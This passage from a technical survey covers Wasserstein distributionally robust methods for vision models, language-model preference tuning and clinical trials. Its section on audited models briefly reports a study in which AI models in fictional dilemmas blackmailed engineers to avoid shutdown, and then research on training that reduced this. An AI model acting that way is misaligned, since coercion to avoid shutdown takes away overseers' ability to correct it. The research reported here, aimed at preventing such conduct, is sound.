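In the census data, people with identical records had different incomes in different places. A Wasserstein ball with fixed labels suits photographs better, because a new camera or place mainly changes the image, and a picture of a fox still shows a fox. But the transport cost is usually computed pixel by pixel, and a change that hardly anyone would notice can be very large by that measure.

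Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel image has alternating black and white columns, where black is 0 and white is 1. If the pattern moves one column to the side, each of the 1,024 pixels changes by 1. The straight-line distance between the two images is √1024 = 32, or about 55 with three color channels. A common adversarial budget for color images of this size is 0.5.

Stripes are an extreme case, since neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. But shifting a color image by one column keeps it within 0.5 of the original only if neighboring pixels typically differ by no more than about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. A clear sky might meet that condition, but few whole photographs would.

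The Wasserstein distance between two collections of images can be smaller than the distance each image moves, because the optimal transport plan can match an image with another image's shifted copy. If half of the striped images begin with a black column and half with a white one, shifting them all produces the same collection, so the distance is zero. If they all begin with a black column, the distance is 32. A small Wasserstein ball based on pixel distance can therefore include a visible change only if the training data contain close matches for most of the new images.

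### Natural shifts and 204 models

Even if the certificate does not cover a new camera, training against small perturbations might still improve accuracy on its images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this with 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Developers had tried to make 86 of the models more robust, for example by adversarial training or special data augmentation. Taori and colleagues knew of no pretrained distributionally robust models for ImageNet, so they included none under that name. But adversarial training with a limit on how much each image can change is the type ∞ Wasserstein method, as the section on neural networks explained.

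More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve to the 78 standard models to predict accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy the curve predicts. Relative robustness is how much an intervention changes a model's accuracy on shifted images. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

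On ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the original test set, effective robustness was essentially unrelated to robustness against adversarial perturbations, with a correlation of −0.05. The results were different for video, where the test takes the worst prediction within a window of about 20 nearly identical frames, the natural shift most like a small perturbation. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they were still less accurate on those frames than the ordinary models, with an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points.

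One exception is ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On this dataset, an adversarially trained model with a modified architecture had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. This is a real improvement on a large shift, but no certificate for a small pixel ball would have predicted it. Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, though not always. The best such model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 expected from the curve, while another, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than expected.

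### Attacks on unfamiliar images

A network that withstands small perturbations of familiar images may not withstand them on unfamiliar ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested this in about 60,700 evaluations of 706 adversarially trained models. Their 23 dataset shifts were eight natural variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise. They also tried six attacks not used in training. The table gives average drops in accuracy under attack, in percentage points. The last column shows the trend extrapolated to a model that resists every attack on familiar images.

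| Training data and attack limit | Drop on shifted images | Drop under new attacks | Predicted ceiling on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 18 | 18 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 27 | 22 | 43% |

The ceilings hold only if the straight line fitted to existing models continues far beyond the best of them. Within the observed range, the line fits well for most shifts, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. For fog on ImageNet its slope is about 0.1, so a gain of ten points in robustness on clear images corresponds to a gain of about one point on foggy ones.

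Robustness to small perturbations partly carries over to shifted images. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under attack falls from 70.7 percent to 44.4 on shifted images, and accuracy without an attack falls from 93.2 percent to 76.0. A much less robust model falls from 43.3 percent to 25.3 under attack. Li, Wang and colleagues see diminishing returns in such figures because the more robust model loses more points, though it keeps a slightly larger share of its accuracy under attack, 63 percent against 58.

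As with the census shifts, these drops do not contradict any certificate, because a perturbed foggy photograph is outside a small ball around the clear ones.

Three CIFAR-10 models with the same 18-layer architecture show the drawback of this kind of protection. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

| Training method | Familiar images | Shifted images | Familiar, under attack | Shifted, under attack |
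|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Adversarial training with variation regularization | 72.9 | 56.4 | 48.9 | 31.4 |
| Method designed for corrupted images | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

On shifted images without an attack, the third model is almost 16 points more accurate than the first, but any small attack of the permitted size defeats it. Variation regularization penalizes changes in the network's internal features under perturbation. Adding it to minimax training slightly improves accuracy under attack on shifted images, but lowers accuracy by more than 8 points when there is no attack. With or without this penalty, minimax training is not a good choice for someone who expects only new cameras and weather.

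### Current vision models

Most recent work starts from CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers in a shared space, and classifies a photograph by finding the class description closest to it. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares ways to fine-tune one version of CLIP on ImageNet. "Shifted" in the table is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches.

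| Method | ImageNet | Shifted | Shifted, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.35 | 62.60 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.30 | 60.43 | 0.00 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.50 | 66.60 | 0.00 |
| TPGM | 82.85 | 65.50 | 0.00 |

None of these models has any measurable resistance to small pixel attacks, yet CLIP loses fewer than 6 points on the natural shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points but lowers it on the shifted sets. The last two methods avoid that loss by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values. WiSE-FT averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and TPGM limits how far each layer's weights can move. Both resemble an ordinary regularizer, except that they shrink the weights towards their pretrained values instead of zero.

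Training a model to resist pixel attacks does not seem to help with natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) covers classification, segmentation (labeling each part of an image) and answering questions about images. In most of the paper's tests of natural variation, adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP reportedly do worse than the original CLIP.

More training data does not eliminate errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four large CLIP-type models and reports failure rates of 6.3 to 9.5 percent on ImageNet-R and 13.2 to 25.8 percent on moderately corrupted images. Two of the models share a training recipe but differ in the amount of data. The one with more data fails less often, at 8.3 against 9.5 percent on ImageNet-R and 22.0 against 25.8 percent on the corrupted images.

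### Distance in learned features

An advocate can accept all this and blame the pixels. The theory allows any transport cost, and a better one would make a change of color or lighting cheap. Two of the researchers behind the 2017 certificate for smooth networks, Namkoong and Duchi, took this approach a year later with Volpi and others in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018). They measure distance in the network's last hidden layer. If $g(x)$ is the list of features that this layer computes for image $x$, the cost of changing one case into another is

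$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1[y\neq y'].$$

If the network computes the same features for a gray digit and a colored copy, the distance between them in feature space is zero, however many pixels differ.

Training starts with ordinary steps on the original images. The algorithm then copies the images and uses gradient ascent on each copy's pixels to increase the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. It adds the altered copies to the training set with their original labels, continues training, and may repeat these steps several times. The original images stay in the set, so the network does not train on worst cases alone.

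For large $\lambda$, this is again approximately a penalty. The final layer has a weight vector $\theta_j$ for each class and gives class $j$ a probability $p_j$. To first order, the robust loss for an image of class $y$ adds

$$\frac1{2\lambda}\Big\|\theta_y-\sum_j p_j\theta_j\Big\|^2$$

to the ordinary loss. (The paper prints twice this amount, which does not affect the argument.) With two classes whose weight vectors are 4 apart, the penalty is $0.08/\lambda$ when the network gives the true class a probability of 90 percent, and $2/\lambda$ when it gives 50 percent. A ridge penalty on the weights would be the same in both cases. Volpi and colleagues therefore describe their method as a regularizer that depends on the data.

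They prove the approximation only for $\lambda$ above a threshold. For ten classes with weight vectors of length 1, the threshold is 20, but several of their experiments used a $\lambda$ of 1 or less. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover those experiments, which test an augmentation method inspired by the theory.

The main experiment trained classifiers on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested them on four other collections. Accuracy was higher than with empirical risk minimization on house numbers, digits with colored backgrounds and synthetic digits. Feature distance also worked better than pixel distance. But accuracy fell on USPS, another set of scanned handwriting that closely resembles MNIST, evidently because the training prepared the classifier for more distant styles.

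Unusually, this study also compares the method with regularization. On the three more distant collections, the method outperformed dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding it to a ridge penalty improved on ridge alone, so it does more than shrink the weights. However, Volpi and colleagues did not train a network with the explicit penalty above, so the study does not show whether the adversary is needed.

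They also labeled objects in simulated street scenes, training in one kind of weather or season and testing in others. Their method usually did better than empirical risk minimization, and always did when trained on night images. The right size of shift is unknown in advance, and they acknowledge that they cannot properly cross-validate $\lambda$. For digits, they suggest training seven models with different values of $\lambda$ and using the most confident one for each image. That can fail if a model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar style.

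### Prompts and worst-case styles

*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to CLIP. The method keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains only prompts, which are extra input vectors that steer its text and image parts. A language model first describes the features of each class that stay the same across styles, such as a horse's body shape but not its color. The descriptions then guide the prompts towards these features.

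The Wasserstein part then acts after the first layer of the image network, replacing the mean and spread of each feature channel with a blend of those of other training images. The method chooses the blend adversarially, taking ten gradient steps to increase the loss minus a penalty on how far the final features move. It then trains the prompts on both the original and the restyled features. A final component compares each test image with the average features of each class in each training style.

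Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five domain-generalization benchmarks, where a model trains on some styles or places and is then tested on one it has not seen. One benchmark, TerraIncognita, contains wildlife photographs from camera traps at four locations. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Average of five benchmarks | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 70.16 | 33.40 |
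| Empirical risk minimization | 72.20 | 52.30 |
| The method's 2024 version, without worst-case styles | 77.83 | 57.10 |
| SIMPLE+, the best competitor | 78.10 | 59.00 |
| Full method | 78.73 | 59.32 |

The full method beats empirical risk minimization by 6.5 points, but little of that gain comes from the Wasserstein part, the worst-case styles. In four ablations with different combinations of the other components, adding these styles raised the average by 0.63 to 0.80 points. In the full method, they account for 0.76 of the 5.29 points gained over the simplest prompt-tuned baseline, or about a seventh. They help more on the camera traps, where they add 1.82 points.

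Cheng and colleagues also varied how the method chooses styles. With text and image prompts but no restyling, the average was 77.51. A fixed blend of styles raised it to 77.68 and an adversarial blend to 78.28, so most of this small gain came from searching for the worst case rather than from extra variety. But when the method learned the mean and spread directly instead of blending those of real images, the average was 77.76. Limiting the search to combinations of real styles therefore mattered about as much as having an adversary. No variant replaced the adversary with a penalty on feature gradients.

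When they trained on a single style, as Volpi and colleagues did, they used only the text component. The strong results from those tests, such as 90.36 percent on a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, are therefore not evidence that the Wasserstein component helps.

### When the features fail

The radius $r$ of a feature-space ball still has to cover the real shift, and the size of shift that a given radius covers now depends on the network. Because the final layer is linear, the usual classification loss can rise by at most $D$ per unit of feature distance, where $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. By the Lipschitz bound from the first section, the worst-case loss over a type 1 ball is at most the training loss plus $rD$. An ordinary penalty on the final weights can lower $D$.

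With a training loss of 0.20, $D = 4$ and a radius of 0.1, the certificate is $0.20 + 4 \times 0.1 = 0.60$. Doubling every feature and halving the final weights leaves all the predictions the same but lowers $D$ to 2 and the certificate to 0.40. The network is no safer, because every real change in the images now moves the features twice as far. Rescaling all features to a fixed length, as CLIP does, prevents the certificate from being lowered this way, but it does not make the features appropriate for the new data.

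Suppose a network has learned to recognize cows mostly by green pasture. A cow on a beach then has features close to those of a camel in the desert and far from those of other cows. The beach photographs therefore fall outside any Wasserstein ball of moderate radius in feature space, although a person would see the same animal in a different place. Small changes in feature space hardly affect the network's output. If the network hasn't learned the features that identify the animal, the ball excludes the shift that will cause errors.

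The quality of CLIP's features can vary greatly between tasks. Without further training, CLIP correctly classifies 96.2 percent of images in the benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but only 33.4 percent of those from the camera traps. Cheng and colleagues suspect that its descriptions of rare animals, such as the bobcat, are too close to those of common ones, such as the cat. Features that handle a change from photograph to sketch may be poor at distinguishing species in a new forest.

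Their theory has the same problem. It bounds the loss within a ball around the training domains, but they do not show that the test domain lies inside that ball. The search over styles also covers only part of the ball and may miss its worst case, so the loss it finds is not an upper bound. They acknowledge that changing means and spreads may not capture complex shifts.

With unlabeled photographs from the new location, the modeller could partly check whether it lies inside the ball by computing the Wasserstein distance between their features and those of the training images. Ignoring labels can only reduce the distance, so the true distance is at least as large as the computed one, apart from sampling error. If the computed distance exceeds the radius, the new location is therefore outside the ball, but the location may still be outside when the computed distance is smaller, for example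 because some species are more common there and images with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart.

A better feature space would have separate coordinates for things like position, lighting and background. The one-column shift would then be a small move along a single coordinate, and an engineer could set a radius from how much a camera is likely to move. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, want such a space so that they can describe a real shift as a transport map simple enough for a person to understand. For tables of data, they find maps that change only a few features or move each cluster of cases by a fixed amount. They write that doing this for real image shifts would first require several advances, including a way to find features with separate, meaningful dimensions. For images, they instead suggest showing people pairs from before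 and after translation to the new style, which can help an operator recognize what has changed but does not supply a radius.

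## Language models trained on human preferences: robust objectives and the shifts of deployment

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually tune it on preferences. A person, or a second model trained to imitate people's ratings, picks the better of two answers to a prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the preferred answer more probable compared with the other, relative to a fixed reference model, usually the model before this tuning. Users may later ask different questions (a covariate shift). They may also choose differently when given the same question and answers (a conditional shift), because preferences vary by region, culture and time.

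### Preference tuning as logistic regression

Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to prompt $s$. If people prefer $a^+$ to $a^-$, the DPO loss is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ of the margin

$$m=c\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right],$$

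where the developer sets the scale $c$. The reference model has a margin of zero on every pair, so its loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, whatever people prefer.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on log-linear models, in which the log-probability of an answer is $\theta^\top\psi(s,a)$ plus a constant for each prompt, with fixed features $\psi$. The constants cancel, and the margin becomes $c\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top u$, where $u$ is the difference between the two answers' features. Training is then an ordinary logistic regression on $u$. If we measure distance between feature differences, the bound from the section on norm penalties applies, and the worst-case loss over a type 1 ball is at most the training loss plus $r\,c\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|_*$. The penalty pulls the model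 towards the reference, much as the fine-tuning methods for CLIP do.

The bound also covers reversed preferences, because a reversal turns $u$ into $-u$, a move of $2\|u\|$. Suppose the training loss is 0.30, $c\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|_*$ is 2 and every $u$ has length 1. If a tenth of the comparisons are reversed in deployment, the new distribution is at most 0.2 away, and the certificate is 0.30 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.70. The untuned reference model has a guaranteed loss of 0.693, which is slightly lower. The certificate is too pessimistic here, since the tuned model's true loss after such reversals is at most 0.50, but a developer who chose the model with the better guarantee would leave it untuned.

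Even a tight certificate would bound only how well the model ranks recorded answers. In deployment, the tuned model writes its own answers, which may not resemble any in the training pairs, and a low DPO loss does not guarantee that they are good.

### A theorem about parameters

The ball that Xu and colleagues define contains distributions over whole cases, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. In principle it covers new questions, new answers and changed preferences. Their theorem compares the robust parameters $\hat\theta$ computed from $n$ pairs with the parameters $\theta^*$ that robust training would choose, at the same radius, if it knew the source distribution exactly. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

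$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{K}{\gamma\mu}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\alpha)}{n}},\qquad K=\log(1+e^{4cB}),\quad \gamma=\frac{c^2e^{4cB}}{(1+e^{4cB})^2}.$$

The model must be log-linear, with features of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most $B$. A coverage assumption also requires the feature differences to have a mean square of at least $\mu$ in every direction, under every distribution in the ball.

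None of the three claims in the first section follows from this theorem. It shows that training will find the robust model given enough data, but not how well that model does under any shift. The bound is also loose. With $B=1$, $c=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, it is about 20,600 divided by $\sqrt n$. The squared distance between two permitted parameter vectors is at most 4, so the bound is informative only with more than 26 million comparisons. Since $\mu$ can be at most 4 divided by the number of features, a value of 0.1 already assumes no more than 40 features.

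Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the proof by Xu and colleagues, who show that the training and true robust losses are close for any parameters fixed in advance, then apply this result to parameters chosen from the data without accounting for the optimizer's curse. Sahu and Wells prove a bound that covers all parameters at once and depends explicitly on the number of features. In the original theorem, the parameter error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells prove the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for robust training too, under additional regularity conditions, so robustness need not make estimation slower.

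### The objective used in training

Searching all distributions over prompts and answers is infeasible, so Xu and colleagues train with a gradient penalty that approximates the worst-case loss over a type 2 Wasserstein ball when the radius is small. The approximation result they rely on assumes that the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ with the sample size $n$, which suits sampling error but not a change in the user population.

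Words cannot move by small amounts, so they take the gradient with respect to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of words inside the model. They also drop the square root from the penalty, because each processor handles only a few pairs at a time and the root of such a small average is noisy. The loss for pair $i$ becomes

$$\ell_i+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_i\|^2.$$

They justify the change by noting that a number above 1 is larger than its square root, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the old one. For gradients below 1, however, the new penalty is smaller than the old one. For example, a gradient of 0.1 adds $0.01\rho$ instead of $0.1\rho$.

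The squared penalty has a better justification in the formulation of Sinha and colleagues, which reduces the adversary's gain by a fixed amount $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance. Moving a pair with gradient $g$ a distance $t$ then gains the adversary about $gt-\lambda t^2$, which is at most $g^2/(4\lambda)$. The robustness parameter $\rho$ of Xu and colleagues is therefore $1/(4\lambda)$ rather than a radius. Setting $\rho=0.005$ corresponds to $\lambda=50$, at which a pair with a gradient of 1 moves by 0.01.

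The method as trained is therefore ordinary gradient regularization, with no certificate of its own. The penalty is also poorly suited to the shift that motivates the method, because reversing a preference means swapping two whole answers, which are usually too far apart in embedding space for a gradient estimate to be reliable.

### Scores against the ordinary and Kullback-Leibler methods

Xu and colleagues call their method WDPO and compare it with KLDPO, a version that uses Kullback-Leibler balls. If the data include people who disagree with the majority, KLDPO can give more weight to the dissenters' comparisons.

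The first experiment tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, with a weight of 0.1 on anger, then tested it on mixtures with increasing weight on anger. DPO deteriorated as the mixture changed, while both robust methods stayed stable and did better than DPO. The second experiment tuned a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of equally weighted qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures, three of which were absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

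The third experiment used general benchmarks, scored in percent. For the smaller model, the table shows each robust method at the better of two settings, along with the DPO run that Xu and colleagues stopped early to limit overfitting.

| Benchmark | DPO, 1B | WDPO, 1B | KLDPO, 1B | DPO, 3B | WDPO, 3B | KLDPO, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 48 | 52 | 56 | 55 | 62 | 74 |
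| Varied hard tasks | 35 | 36 | 36 | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Graduate-level science | 27 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Multistep reasoning | 35 | 34 | 32 | 36 | 36 | 35 |
| General knowledge | 17 | 19 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Average | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.3 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 38.7 |

Almost all of WDPO's advantage over DPO is in following instructions. WDPO's other smaller-model setting has the same average as DPO with early stopping, which is a form of regularization. KLDPO does much better on the 3-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues did not run WDPO on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, because the method needs two gradient computations per step.

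Reward models chose the preferred answers in all three experiments, so the experiments don't test how people in different places disagree. Within each group of experiments, all the methods also used the same scale $c$, which controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its reference. Retuning $c$ would have been the obvious regularized alternative to a robust objective.

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (October 2026) retested WDPO on preference pairs built from short emotional texts. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the reward that determined the preferences, and then combined all three changes. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

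| Test data | DPO, Qwen 0.5B | WDPO, Qwen 0.5B | DPO, LLaMA 1B | WDPO, LLaMA 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 86.87 | 84.87 | 88.75 | 87.53 |
| Different groups | 81.80 | 82.72 | 88.23 | 87.24 |
| Reworded prompts | 83.17 | 85.08 | 87.81 | 87.78 |
| Different preferences | 82.93 | 84.01 | 86.91 | 85.28 |
| All three changes | 82.60 | 84.21 | 87.44 | 86.71 |

On the Qwen model, WDPO scores two points below DPO without a shift and one to two points above it under each shift, as one would hope from a robust method. On the LLaMA model, WDPO scores below DPO with or without a shift. DPO loses less than two points under any shift there, so WDPO has little loss to prevent.

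### A separate ball for each preference

Jian and Yang's own method has three parts, each with its own radius. One reweights groups, one perturbs the embeddings of prompts, and one lets the adversary flip the label of each pair with probability up to $\rho$. As with label changes in ordinary logistic regression, a flip adds exactly the margin to the loss, so the worst case for the last part needs no approximation:

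$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(0,m).$$

A larger margin always lowers the ordinary DPO loss, whereas this loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is about 2.2 when $\rho=0.1$, and at $m=0$ once $\rho$ reaches one half. A policy with a margin of zero on every pair is again the reference model.

For positive margins, this formula equals the label smoothing loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho m$. Label smoothing is a common regularizer that treats each recorded label as wrong with probability $\rho$. The two losses differ only on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, where smoothing gives a slightly lower loss. A developer can add this difference to the smoothing loss to get the exact certificate for a smoothed model.

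The radius also has to be larger than it may seem, because each ball is centered on a single recorded choice. If people split 60 to 40 over two answers, the true distribution of their choices is at least 0.4 away from any one person's choice. A ball with $\rho=0.1$ then excludes even the distribution of choices in the population that supplied the training data.

In Jian and Yang's tests, the benefits of the method's parts do not match the shifts they are meant for. When preferences changed, the label part alone raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 82.93 to 83.28 percent, while perturbing prompts alone raised it to 85.02 percent and the full method raised it to 85.44 percent. This looks more like a general benefit of regularization than protection against a particular shift, though Jian and Yang did not compare the method with label smoothing or a tuned $c$.

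### A ball of tasks

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, put a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of tasks instead of the distribution of cases. Each task is a linear regression with its own weight vector $w$ in $d$ dimensions, and the prompt contains $N$ examples of inputs and noisy outcomes. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Real language models have many layers and nonlinear attention.

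For a type 2 ball of radius $r$ around a normal distribution of tasks, they state the bound

$$\text{worst-case loss}\ \le\ \text{loss without a shift}+C\,r\sqrt{\frac dh}+\frac{r^2}{2\sqrt N}+\text{a term of order }\frac1N,$$

where $h$ is the dimension of each attention head, their measure of capacity. For a fixed allowance of extra loss, the tolerated radius then grows like $\sqrt h$, so a model with four times the head dimension tolerates a shift twice as large. The number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grows like $r^2$.

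The dependence on capacity is an assumption, though. The proof's calculation of how strongly predictions respond to the task contains no $h$, and the factor $\sqrt{d/h}$ enters through what the appendix calls scaling assumptions. The proof checker Lean verified the derivation from stated axioms, but it did not check whether those assumptions hold for a real model.

They also conflict with another step in the argument. Zhang and colleagues state that the trained model's predictions are exactly those of ridge regression, with a penalty $k$ equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights in pretraining. If so, models with different head dimensions make the same predictions and have the same worst-case loss. We can work out that loss when $N$ is much larger than $d$. Ridge regression shrinks the weights by a factor of about $N/(N+k)$, so apart from noise its worst-case squared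 error is about

$$\Big(\frac{k}{N+k}\Big)^2(R+r)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean squared length of $w$ before the shift. With $k=R=r=1$ and 20 examples, the shift raises this error from 0.0023 to 0.0091. More examples reduce it and a larger $h$ does nothing.

A stronger ridge penalty increases the error, whereas Zhang and colleagues conclude that it makes the model less sensitive to shifts. The penalty does make the predictions respond less to the task, but the correct answers still change with the task. In one of their simulations, models pretrained on more varied tasks, and so with a weaker penalty, tolerated larger shifts. This result fits the formula better than it fits their conclusion.

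Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of flips at which accuracy stayed above 70 percent. In one family of Qwen models given eight examples, the shares were 44, 51, 59 and 47 percent, from the smallest model to the largest. The middle two models stayed above 70 percent accuracy even when most of their examples were mislabeled, which suggests that they relied on what they had learned in training. Across all 21 models, tolerance for flips had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy without any flips. They call this a qualitative stress test because flipping labels does not correspond to a Wasserstein ball of tasks.

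### Shifts in audited models

Developers also worry about situations that differ in kind from those in training. In an earlier study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI models from several companies were tested on fictional dilemmas and sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that prevents this. Training older Claude models on cases close to the test improved their scores on it, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, which resembles the test much less, cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero.

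*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning data alone do not determine how a model generalizes. Before fine-tuning, models were trained on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the specification. A Wasserstein ball around the fine-tuning data is the same for both models. If it contained the new situations and both models had a low worst-case loss over it, both would have to behave well in those situations.

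Neither study tested Wasserstein methods, so the results do not show whether robust training would have helped. They show how hard it would be to choose a transport cost. Giving advice to a person is probably far, in wording or embeddings, from a scenario in which the model itself could blackmail someone, yet training on advice changed the model's behavior in the blackmail scenario. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists as one limit of robust DPO that the transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar.

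For a certificate to cover shifts between training and deployment, each case would have to be a whole episode, including the instructions, the available tools and the model's actions, and the loss would have to score the model's conduct in it. The distance between two episodes would need to be small only if the model's conduct in them is similar. Researchers would then have to bound how fast the loss can rise with that distance and measure how far deployment is from training, for example on a sample of real conversations. Because the model's actions affect what happens next in an episode, they would need to repeat the measurement after each round of training.

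Audits could test such a distance. Suppose the average misconduct score in training is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score can rise by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and the audit scenarios are 0.1 away under a type 1 distance. The certified upper bound on the average audit score is then 0.06. If auditors find an average of 0.20, beyond what chance could explain, either the limit of 0.5 or the measured distance is wrong.

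## Past patients in a clinical trial: a radius set to the expected drift

The distance between two conversations with a language model is hard to measure. Distance is much simpler to measure in a clinical trial with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a tumor shrinks, because a patient's outcome can change only from failure to success or back. The people running a trial also need a bound on error more than a better prediction.

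A trial compares patients on a new treatment with controls on the old one. Recruiting enough controls is difficult for a rare disease, and researchers may be reluctant to withhold a promising drug. They can add controls from an earlier trial, but those patients may have been sicker or had different care. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Kimura and Tamano, 2026) proposes a method, BOND, that limits false positives as long as the drift between past and current controls stays within a stated Wasserstein ball.

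### How far a success rate can move

The ball is of type 1. The distance between two patients is the difference in their recorded characteristics plus the difference in their outcomes, so turning a failure into a success counts as a distance of 1. If the success rate at the center is $\mu$ and the radius is $r$, then

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_1(Q,P)\le r}\Pr_Q(y=1)=\min(\mu+r,\,1),\qquad \inf_{Q:\ W_1(Q,P)\le r}\Pr_Q(y=1)=\max(\mu-r,\,0).$$

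The upper limit follows from the Lipschitz bound. A patient's outcome changes by at most the distance the patient moves, so the average outcome changes by at most $r$, and no rate can exceed 1. To reach the limit, the adversary keeps every characteristic fixed and turns a share $r/(1-\mu)$ of the failures into successes. The average distance moved is then exactly $r$, because failures make up $1-\mu$ of the patients.

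If the past success rate is 0.30 and the radius is 0.05, then for every 100 patients the adversary can turn 5 of the 70 failures into successes, which raises the rate to 0.35, or 5 of the 30 successes into failures, which lowers it to 0.25. A past rate of 0.98 could rise only to 1. Kimura and Tamano center the ball on the current trial and require the past patients to lie in it. Because distance is the same in both directions, a past rate of 0.30 is still compatible with any current rate from 0.25 to 0.35.

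The center is the true distribution of current patients, and the test accounts for sampling error separately, so the whole radius can cover drift. The radii for same-source data cover only the gap between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from.

### The test

BOND estimates the control group's success rate as a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the past patients and $1-w$ on the current controls. If the trial has $n$ controls and counts the past patients as $m$ additional ones, then $w=m/(n+m)$. A drift of $\Delta$ in the past patients' rate shifts the estimate by $w\Delta$. False positives become more likely if the past patients did worse than current controls would, because the treatment then looks better by comparison. The test subtracts the largest such error from the estimated benefit:

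$$\frac{\text{treated rate}-\text{blended control rate}-w\min(r,\mu)}{\text{standard error}}\ \ge\ 1.96.$$

If the treatment has no benefit, the chance of passing this test (the type I error rate) is at most 2.5 percent in a large trial, for every past distribution in the ball. Kimura and Tamano also prove that the constant subtracted is the smallest that works, because with any smaller one, some drift inside the ball makes a false positive almost certain as the trial grows.

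Suppose that 43 of 100 treated patients and 30 of 100 controls respond, and that 300 past patients had a response rate of 0.30. Without the past patients, the standard error is 0.067 and the test statistic is 1.93, just short of 1.96. Using all 300 gives $w=0.75$ and lowers the standard error to 0.055. With no allowance for drift, the statistic would be 2.38. A radius of 0.05 subtracts 0.0375 from the estimated benefit and lowers the statistic to 1.70, so in this trial using all the past patients with this allowance for drift is worse than using none.

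### The loss of power

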